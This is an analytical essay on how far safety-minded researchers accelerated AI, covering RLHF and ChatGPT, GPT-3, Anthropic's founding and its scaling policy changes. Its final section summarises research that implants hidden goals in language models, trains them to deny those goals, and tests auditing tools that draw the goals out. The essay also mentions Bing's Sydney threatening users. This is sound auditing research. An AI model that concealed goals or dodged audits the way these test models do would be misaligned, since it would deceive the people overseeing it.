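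Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the rationalist forum where Christiano's post appeared, found this very hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He estimated in the comments that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF because he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

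Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable". Part of the disagreement was about what counted as AI investment. Habryka counted everything, including internal spending at companies like Google, and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that basis ChatGPT had added 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

To support the $10 billion figure, Habryka guessed that AI investment might swing by about half from one year to the next, and that about half of the swing depended on which products took off. By those guesses, products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of the swing, and $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years. After UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

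Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, every company would have to find work for about 55,000 more people, when their total headcounts were only around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies were investing about $50 billion between them. But the effect on when AI arrives depends mostly on ChatGPT's percentage share of the investment, so a smaller total with the same share would reduce the $10 billion without changing the acceleration much.

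Christiano also objected that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, Google's decisions and everything else were each credited with such a large effect, the total would far exceed the actual investment. He later pointed out a mistake in this argument. The squares of independent effects add, so 100 causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Another commenter gave the example of two founders who would never have started a company without each other, so each can truthfully claim the whole company as a counterfactual contribution.

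### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a rise of 2% to 5% in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. If the rise lasted only one year, he thought the effect would be less than a week. He estimated that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

A rough calculation gives similar numbers. If investment doubles every year, 2% more money puts a field about a week and a half ahead of where it would have been, and 5% more puts it nearly four weeks ahead. Progress also depends on skilled people, who take longer to find than money, so the real effect should be smaller. But if investment grows by only 25% a year, the same 2% to 5% puts the field about 5 to 11 weeks ahead. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast spending would have grown without ChatGPT.

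Habryka guessed that each dollar of the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as a dollar of ordinary AI spending, because a much larger share would go to companies aiming at AGI. He didn't apply this multiplier directly to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks, but doing so gives 3 to 10 weeks. If RLHF was responsible for only half of ChatGPT's impact, which was Habryka's minimum, its share is 1.5 to 5 weeks. His own overall estimate for ChatGPT was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he saw a small chance that it had made the race between companies much worse.

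| Estimate | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2% to 5% more investment in one year only | under 1 week |
| Christiano, 2% to 5% more investment | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano, ChatGPT's release as a whole | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks with Habryka's multiplier (not a figure either of them gave) | 3 to 10 weeks |
| The same, with half the credit going to RLHF (also not a figure either of them gave) | 1.5 to 5 weeks |
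| Habryka, ChatGPT's release as a whole | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He believed they would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT would have brought the investment boom forward by at most about 15 weeks, and AGI by less, since AGI depends on more than money.

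These estimates date from early 2023 and may be too low. SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI alone was three times what Habryka thought ChatGPT had added to the whole industry. But OpenAI and its rivals had released much better models by then, so not all the later investment was due to ChatGPT. Even if the true speedup was several times Habryka's highest estimate, it would be about a year, far less than the five years that some forum members blame on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together.

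Habryka worried at least as much about how many companies had joined the race. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the specialist AI laboratories, and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors, and that a series of startling products might make the public more supportive of regulation. None of the estimates in weeks reflects this dispute very well.

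### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. He gave more credit to the chat format, which ordinary people could use easily, and to improvements in the underlying models since GPT-3. Another commenter also thought people were excited mainly because the product was free and convenient, and guessed that a chatbot built with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors just as much.

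OpenAI began offering developers models trained to follow instructions in early 2022, but this didn't start a boom. That shows better training wasn't sufficient for ChatGPT's success. It might still have been necessary, because a free and convenient chatbot that insulted its users could have failed quickly.

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) makes this argument using Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Nielsen thinks that newspapers would still be treating AI as a minor story for the inside pages if ChatGPT had been as offensive as Tay. He admires the honesty of Christiano's post but thinks that practical alignment work speeds up AI. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) extends the criticism to much of alignment research.

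In the InstructGPT experiments, raters preferred models trained with all three steps to models trained only on demonstrations. So RLHF did improve the answers, but we can't tell from this how many of ChatGPT's users would have left without the improvement.

The commenters also compared two later OpenAI models. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a modest improvement. One user had found the older model unimpressive in conversation but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it was released. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, which had come out just days earlier.

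This comparison can't settle the argument, because OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods between the two models. Both depended on human ratings, so the comparison mostly tests the reinforcement learning step. If RLHF means any training on people's judgements of a model's answers, text-davinci-002 had some of it too. Christiano's claim about example conversations is harder to test, since neither model relied on them alone.

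### What Sydney showed

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, soon became notorious for threatening users and telling a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, using the next best methods. Habryka saw this as new evidence. If Gwern was right, he argued, Sydney showed what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF, and Sydney was "economically unviable".

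He expected Microsoft to end up using RLHF to fix it. This was a better test than the benchmarks in one respect, because a company launching a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, especially when thousands of people are trying to provoke them. Gwern pointed out in the discussion that two models can score similarly on ordinary questions and still differ greatly under that kind of pressure.

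But Gwern also noted that Sydney could search the web, which ChatGPT couldn't do at the time, and that users were deliberately putting material online for it to find. Another participant agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which the participant hadn't seen text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, do. Neither of those models had RLHF in the narrow sense, though. Habryka admitted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he doubted it and suggested a bet.

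Microsoft later confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4, so the two products also ran on different underlying models. Sydney is good evidence that a powerful model with poor post-training can embarrass a large company, but it is only weak evidence about careful supervised training, even if Gwern's guess was right.

The evidence supports a position between Habryka's and Christiano's. RLHF probably made ChatGPT safer to release and somewhat better to talk to. Habryka first claimed that RLHF was the only substantial difference from GPT-3, which is wrong because the underlying model had also improved. His later estimate, that RLHF deserves at least half the credit, is possible but looks high.

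### Would others have built it soon?

Christiano always thought RLHF would have been developed before long anyway. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading the project. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good.

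Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman might have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help sell AI. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka also said that only Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, had developed a similar method between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which makes his point stronger.

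He had overlooked DeepMind. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow alongside ChatGPT and Claude as a system trained this way. DeepMind had announced Sparrow two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Irving, who had started OpenAI's language model team, had moved to DeepMind and was one of Sparrow's senior researchers. DeepMind staff had also helped write the 2017 paper. So OpenAI wasn't the only company able to build such a chatbot, but DeepMind hadn't discovered the method independently.

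*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, uses Christiano's post as an example of a dangerous argument. Conjecture replies that markets only approach efficiency when competition is heavy, so a valuable idea can go unused for a while. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that some people had earlier dismissed his warnings by saying that if RLHF were commercially important, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. If he remembered correctly, that prediction was wrong, which is a reason to be less confident about how quickly others would have developed RLHF.

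Still, a delay of many years seems unlikely. Human ratings are an obvious way to improve a product that has to please people, and a method for using them had been public since the 2017 paper. A fairer comparison would also imagine that the paper and the years of engineering that followed it had never happened. Without them, companies might have needed an extra year or two to develop RLHF, although they could have launched a good chatbot before then with simpler methods.

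### Credit for safety

If others would have built RLHF anyway, Christiano can't easily take much credit for its benefits either. One commenter argued that either the work made no difference, because other people would have done it, or it did harm by speeding up AI.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." The same is true of most science and engineering, where someone else would usually have made the discovery later. He also rejected the second half of the dilemma, because research can do some harm and still do more good than harm.

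His best argument is about timing. Suppose that safety researchers had a working version of RLHF in 2019, and that companies would have developed one on their own in mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. The early research then gives companies a six-month head start and safety researchers about four years to study the method. Replaceability limits both the harm and the benefit, but it doesn't make them equal.

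The four years were less useful than Christiano had hoped. He admits that most attempts to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models. He had expected methods like debate to give interesting results on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. He calls this the most compelling argument that his work didn't have much impact, because researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with smaller models.

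His defence also weakens the case that RLHF made products safer. He says developers could have fixed most of the same problems in cruder ways. If so, RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT's success, but users would also have had a fairly well-behaved chatbot without it. The remaining benefit is what researchers learned by having the method early, which is harder to measure than a surge of investment.

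Christiano thinks the bigger argument against people like him is that safety-minded researchers helped train large language models in the first place.

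## GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

The most important of those models was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. Dario Amodei, Christiano's former manager, co-led the work on it. He and several colleagues then left to found Anthropic, which promised to put safety first and now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable models.

### What a scaling law is

In the 2010s many AI researchers expected progress to come mainly from cleverer designs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much progress came from size alone. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and tested how well each predicted text it had not seen.

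They measured this with the loss, which is −log p averaged over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. As long as a model had plenty of text to learn from, its loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, that the researchers fitted to their results. This relationship is a power law. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5% whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion.

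The returns diminish quickly. To halve the loss through size alone, a developer would need a model about 9,000 times larger. But *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was over 100 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model of GPT-2's size and 1.60 for one of GPT-3's, which means the typical probability the model gives to the right next token rises from about 10% to about 20%.

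Nobody could be sure of this in advance, because the largest model in the experiments was only as big as GPT-2. Kaplan and his colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but wrote that it eventually had to.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. A developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

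Predictable returns made large training runs easier to fund. A laboratory could train a series of small models cheaply and use the results to estimate how a far more expensive model would perform. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj writes that nobody would have wanted to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without this knowledge.

That goes too far. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before the paper came out. OpenAI's researchers were already working on scaling laws that year, though, and Microsoft may have seen early results. The formula also predicts only the loss, not whether anyone will pay for the model, so the people who paid for GPT-3 had to bet that better predictions would lead to something useful. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't.

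### Who pushed for GPT-3

Four of the paper's ten authors, including Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. In a 2022 interview that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, Amodei said the group had been trying to make a "focused bet" at OpenAI on "scaling plus safety". According to Anthropic's own history, its future founders developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of those results.

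The journalist Karen Hao gives a more detailed account in her book *Empire of AI*, which henryaj quotes. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for the new model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted this would work. Some preferred to scale up more gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and other OpenAI leaders supported him.

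Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* describes Hao as one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has said on a forum that Hao isn't a reliable source on Anthropic. On this point, though, Hao's account agrees with the company's own.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. This took about 3 × 10^23 calculations, based on the scaling paper's rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for every token. A machine doing a million billion calculations a second would have needed about ten years.

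People who feared powerful AI had several reasons to build GPT-3. Amodei wanted to try human feedback on models that could do more than play simple games. His group also thought that someone else would soon scale up language models, and that getting there first would give them time to make the models safe. They expected OpenAI to be slow to release GPT-3, but the company began selling access within months, so any plan to keep the model private until it was safe had failed.

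### How much GPT-3 sped things up

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that the by-products of safety research are a small part of AI progress, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed anything up. He thinks GPT-3 is an exception. In his view, AI researchers have persistently made the mistake of preferring clever ideas to paying for larger models. If safety-minded people sped up AI, he thinks they did so almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner than others would have, especially with GPT-3. They did this on purpose, because they expected a big advance in capabilities.

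The size of the acceleration then depends on how long the mistake would have lasted without them. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis* that the idea was still very unpopular. He thought few organisations would change their research because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race.

He was largely right about Google at first. A forum critic of Anthropic who draws on Hao's book writes that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research couldn't persuade executives to spend much more on language models. They changed their minds only after ChatGPT. This suggests that GPT-3 didn't start the race by itself. But it also suggests that Google's executives probably weren't about to build something similar on their own.

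Researchers were quicker to see GPT-3's importance. Several participants in a discussion of the model, summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), expected much larger models to keep improving. By the end of 2021, DeepMind had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. That could mean DeepMind would have scaled up anyway, or that it was following OpenAI's example.

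In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, GPT-3 might have brought AGI forward by more than the 8 to 16 weeks he attributed to ChatGPT. Anthropic's forum critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and assigns much of the responsibility to Amodei's circle. Neither shows a calculation for GPT-3 itself.

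Christiano's guess that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by only a few days doesn't contradict these larger figures. If 30 people had each sped up progress by 0.3% over four years, their combined effect would have been about four months.

Besides the scaling laws, Amodei's group published its methods. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, listed the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight models of increasing size. Henryaj contrasts this with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings from most other scientists and urged colleagues to do the same, until he learned that Germany was working on a bomb.

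OpenAI had been more careful with GPT-2. Jack Clark, then its policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, delayed the release of the code by about nine months. Amodei's group had a weak case for publishing the scaling laws if they believed that scaling was dangerous and that few others had noticed it. Publishing did less harm if they believed others were about to discover the same thing, but in that case discovering it first couldn't have given them much time.

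### A small share of a large field

In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant argued that safety-minded people had done a fairly small share of all capabilities work but a much larger share of the work by people who took general AI seriously. Most other AI researchers didn't take the idea seriously at the time. The participant thought this was how the safety community came to help create the laboratories that aim at AGI.

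Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 100 of them are trying to build AGI, and 40 of those 100 worry about its dangers. The worried researchers are 0.4% of the field but 40% of the group trying to build AGI. If that group produced 5% of the progress towards AGI, and everyone in it contributed equally, the worried researchers were responsible for 2% of the progress. If the group produced half, they were responsible for 20%. People who say "we hardly mattered" tend to be thinking of the 0.4%, while their critics are thinking of the 40%.

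Another participant replied that helping to found a laboratory should count as capabilities work, which would make the safety community's share of that work very significant. That seems right, since a laboratory's later results depend on its founding. But this approach makes it easy to count the same product several times.

The first participant also concluded that one more person who joins a laboratory because of safety worries probably speeds up AI development much less than an early employee did, since many AI researchers were discussing AGI openly by 2026. Another participant replied that most researchers who talk about AGI are following fashion and still find superintelligence too strange to plan for. People at Anthropic do plan for it, and this participant thought that doing so had helped the company catch up with DeepMind and OpenAI after starting far behind, which would mean that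 taking the danger seriously still makes people better at building dangerous AI.

### The split and the first investors

In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao calls the departure from OpenAI "The Divorce". She writes that Amodei and his co-founders took the possibility of catastrophe much more seriously than Altman did. They also objected that he hadn't been open about the deal with Microsoft and that he told people whatever would win their agreement. She writes that Amodei considered this behaviour immoral and thought it could put humanity at risk.

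Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. The investors included Tallinn, who had earlier invested in DeepMind, and Moskovitz, whom Karnofsky had advised to invest. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, bought $500 million of shares about a year later, though people sometimes place this purchase in the first round.

Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic on a forum. He says well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want pressure for profit to shape their early strategy. He concedes that having such investors may have helped them recruit. His general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety.

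Tallinn has an interest in believing this argument, but it is plausible. Anthropic's founders had just trained the most impressive language model in the world, and investors much richer than Tallinn, including Amazon, later gave them billions. Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the rationalist community, turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn also worried about signalling approval, but he still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

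The FTX money is harder to dismiss because it was four times as much as the first round and arrived before ChatGPT made AI companies easy to fund. Bankman-Fried, whom MacAskill had persuaded to earn money in order to give it away, was then one of the movement's largest donors. His shares carried no votes, so the investment gave the movement no control over Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022.

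Hao reports that funding for AI safety research from donors close to effective altruism rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, more than double its average over the previous seven years. The movement also supplied staff to the leading laboratories. Online forums encouraged readers to take jobs there. Some recruits joined Anthropic, and others replaced many of the safety-minded people who had left OpenAI.

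### Anthropic's reasons and its record

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, because weaker ones don't have the problems that matter most. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which customers and governments come to expect the precautions that one careful company takes. And it believes that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better to have careful people among the leaders.

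A defender on the forum adds that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main effect is that the people who do this work care less about the danger, and the delay is a much smaller effect. This is a reasonable argument for joining an existing laboratory, but a weaker one for starting a new laboratory, which adds another competitor.

At first Anthropic seemed willing to hold back. It had a version of Claude, its language model, before ChatGPT came out, but offered it only as a private research preview. Moskovitz came to believe that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Some employees later told a forum member that this was roughly what the company was doing at the time, but that it had never been a commitment. Anthropic has since released models that it describes as advancing the frontier.

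Anthropic's main written promise was the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which sets out the safeguards the company must have in place as its models gain dangerous abilities. Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's shortform*, objected when Anthropic weakened one of the requirements about eight days before announcing that the corresponding protections were in place. After the change, the company's security no longer had to stop employees from stealing a model if they already had access to the systems that process it. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but thought that weakening a requirement at the last minute defeated the purpose of having such a policy.

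The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 was a much bigger change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

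In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so the new condition removes the promise to pause just when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic can reply that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take its place. That may be true, but Anthropic knew this when it made the original pledge, and part of the case for having a careful company at the frontier was that it would stop when others wouldn't.

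Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so some people don't consider the rewrite a violation. One forum member asked what would count as breaking the policy if the company can change it whenever following it becomes too burdensome.

According to the French technology site Clubic (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. At that rate, revenue roughly triples in three months. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July, citing a single source.

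Revenue on this scale makes it hard to argue that Anthropic is merely keeping up with a race between others. Its success gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and its employees have much more to lose from a pause than they did in 2021. The revenue doesn't show that the founders were insincere, since training frontier models is expensive and the profits could also pay for safety research.

By mid-2026 Amodei was complaining that governments couldn't keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would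 do the same (ANI, 2026).

The evaluators are a real concession if they have the access they need and can report bad news. Anthropic also wrote in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. But it hasn't promised to slow down alone, and it launched a new flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. This is consistent with the essay, which asks companies to slow down together, but not with the hope, common among Anthropic's early supporters, that the company would hold back first.

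### Amodei and effective altruism

Amodei says he isn't part of the movement, and he also keeps his distance from the more alarmed people around it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised AI "doomerism" in a January 2026 essay, which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often sounded like religion or science fiction. But he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

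Henryaj, who joined the movement around 2013, describes Amodei differently, calling both him and Christiano early effective altruists. Hao writes that many members of OpenAI's safety group were early followers of the movement. She adds that after FTX collapsed, many people in the technology industry dropped the label but kept the friends, values and vocabulary.

Anthropic has many ties to the movement beyond Amodei's family connection to Karnofsky and his work as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, two of the movement's largest donors, invested in the company. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board, and Christiano was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body Anthropic set up to choose a majority of its directors.

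Amodei can still truthfully say that he isn't a member of the movement. He may share its fear of AI without accepting its ideas about charity, and he doesn't have to adopt a label because his friends and investors use it. But whether he is a member is a separate question from how much the movement helped Anthropic, and "EA-affiliated" fairly describes the company's early years.

### "We hardly mattered" or "we caused this"

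In the case of GPT-3, it is more accurate to say that the effective altruism community sped up AI progress than that it hardly mattered, as long as "community" means a small group of safety-minded researchers at OpenAI. They worked out the scaling laws, argued for a much larger model against sceptical colleagues, and published enough detail for others to follow. No other company seems to have been close to doing the same. GPT-3 probably sped up progress by more than the weeks that Christiano and Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, but there is no good evidence that it did so by as much as five years.

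Effective altruism as a whole deserves less of the blame. The GPT models began with Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, and Microsoft supplied the computer. The movement's donors and recruits helped Anthropic more directly, but the company's founders could probably have raised the first $124 million elsewhere. FTX's $500 million investment in 2022 may have made more difference, because it is less clear who else would have invested that much.

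OpenAI's internal records from 2019 and 2020 might show whether it would have trained a model of GPT-3's size without Amodei's group, and what Microsoft knew about scaling when it invested. Google's plans from those years would help show how soon a rival would have tried to train one. The most useful evidence about Anthropic would be a list of the investors its founders turned down.

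## Applied safety research and the hidden-goal audit

Anthropic's founders thought safety researchers had to experiment on capable models. For years, many other people who worried about AI instead wrote essays and proved theorems about imagined future systems. Some avoided experiments because useful results might help companies build AI faster. Critics think the field wasted time it could have spent learning from real models.

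### What 17 experts called mistakes

In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Nine complained that it relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those in Yudkowsky's essays and in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

| Complaint | Experts who raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract arguments about AI risk | 9 |
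| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic probably shouldn't exist | 5 |
| Research itself too theoretical | 4 |
| Too much deference to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Wrong to campaign for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglect of public opinion and policy | 3 |

McLean didn't ask every expert about each complaint, so the eight who never mentioned abstract arguments may well have agreed with the nine who did. He also chose the experts informally and asked them to name mistakes, so the list is a better guide to what insiders worry about than to how many share each worry.

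One of the experts, Alex Turner, gave an example of the problem. Bostrom had warned against using reinforcement learning to align a general AI, because the AI would learn to maximise its reward and end up tampering with the reward signal. Turner thinks this might be true of some systems but isn't inherent to reinforcement learning. If he is right, only experiments can show which systems behave this way.

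Two experts criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, for relying on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI, saying that when it did most of that work, nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical.

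This is only a partial excuse. One forum reader pointed out that researchers could have looked for weaknesses in Go-playing programs from about 2017, or studied the internals of narrower models. Christiano was already testing RLHF on simulated robots that year. But the experts who complained about theoretical research were mostly talking about the past, and were happier with the amount of experimental work by 2024.

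Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, is a harsher critic, and has written that the San Francisco Bay Area's effective altruists have been unsatisfying on AI risk ever since he started his PhD at Berkeley. In his view, they complained too much relative to what they contributed, overestimated their own skills, deferred to one another, and tended to "armchair analyze deep learning systems" when they should have been guided by experiments. He also rejects the strongest form of longtermism because he gives weight to special obligations and to what people deserve. He hopes AI safety will outgrow the movement.

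Other forum members replied that he was judging a worldwide movement by one group in one region, and that many effective altruists share his complaints. One noted that an established researcher gains little by publicly identifying with the movement. That may partly explain why researchers keep their distance, but it doesn't answer the criticism about experiments.

### Useful work left undone

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* accuses people in the field of coming to care more about delaying AI than about making it safe. The essay quotes MIRI's 2018 announcement that it would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. An insider later admitted that the staff had been wary of discussing their work even with other alignment researchers, in case their way of thinking spread to OpenAI and sped it up. The insider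 thought the staff had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

Nate Soares of MIRI has supported interpretability research but encouraged researchers to keep their findings private if they could significantly advance capabilities. The essay objects that anyone who works out how to build an aligned general intelligence must learn something about building general intelligence. Researchers who avoid everything that might help capabilities will therefore also avoid the most promising alignment work.

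A commenter defended some secrecy. They argued that companies will eventually discover any idea essential to building general AI, so a safety researcher can wait until then to publish work that depends on it. The commenter preferred to decide case by case, but admitted that this was stressful and that they would never know whether they had decided correctly.

Soares's allies also argue that alignment research can do more harm than good if it brings general AI closer. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If general AI is 26 years away, work that brings it forward by two years is disastrous, even if it completes all 900 shareable years, because nobody can finish the four long problems in 24 years.

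The numbers are illustrative, and the argument assumes that researchers can make steady progress on the long problems with current models. If they need models that don't exist yet, delaying those models also delays the research. MIRI's policy of keeping results private is easiest to defend if publishing them would have greatly helped AI companies. One forum reader suspected that MIRI overrated its ideas for making AI more capable, and Ajeya Cotra, another of McLean's experts, thought it had been too secretive. Secrecy also made MIRI's results harder to check, since few outsiders could criticise them.

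### Hiding a goal in a model

One of the movement's main fears is that a model could hide a goal from its developers, and applied researchers have tried to test directly whether developers could find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and had teams audit it. Testing a few such models can't establish which auditing methods work in general, so Marks and others later helped build a much larger test, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes.

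The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each one in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, which they trained to play a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed PRISM-4 behaving in the chosen way, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluators observing the behaviour in PRISM-4. An earlier study by Marks and colleagues inspired this use of documents.

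At this stage the models often confessed when asked. The researchers used an automated system to find prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing, and trained on the results. They trained half the models simply to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and made the models harder to catch. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of teaching concealment gave 56 models.

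The auditor was also an AI, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times.

### What the auditor found

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time, doing best on behaviours that showed up in ordinary conversation. The most useful tools used another AI to write many varied prompts for the model, then collected the model's responses. One of these tools removed the chat format and had the model continue raw text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another, based on a technique from the 2025 study, reached 53.2% by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant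 may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

None of these tools looks inside the model. Interpretability researchers hope to do better by reading its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each word or part of a word. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list x as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

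Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f gives the strength of that pattern. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero, so only a few features out of a very large set are active at once. Researchers can look at which texts activate a feature and give it a label, such as "flattery" or "legal documents". If a flattery feature is active when a user asks about tax, an auditor can treat that as a clue to a possible hidden goal.

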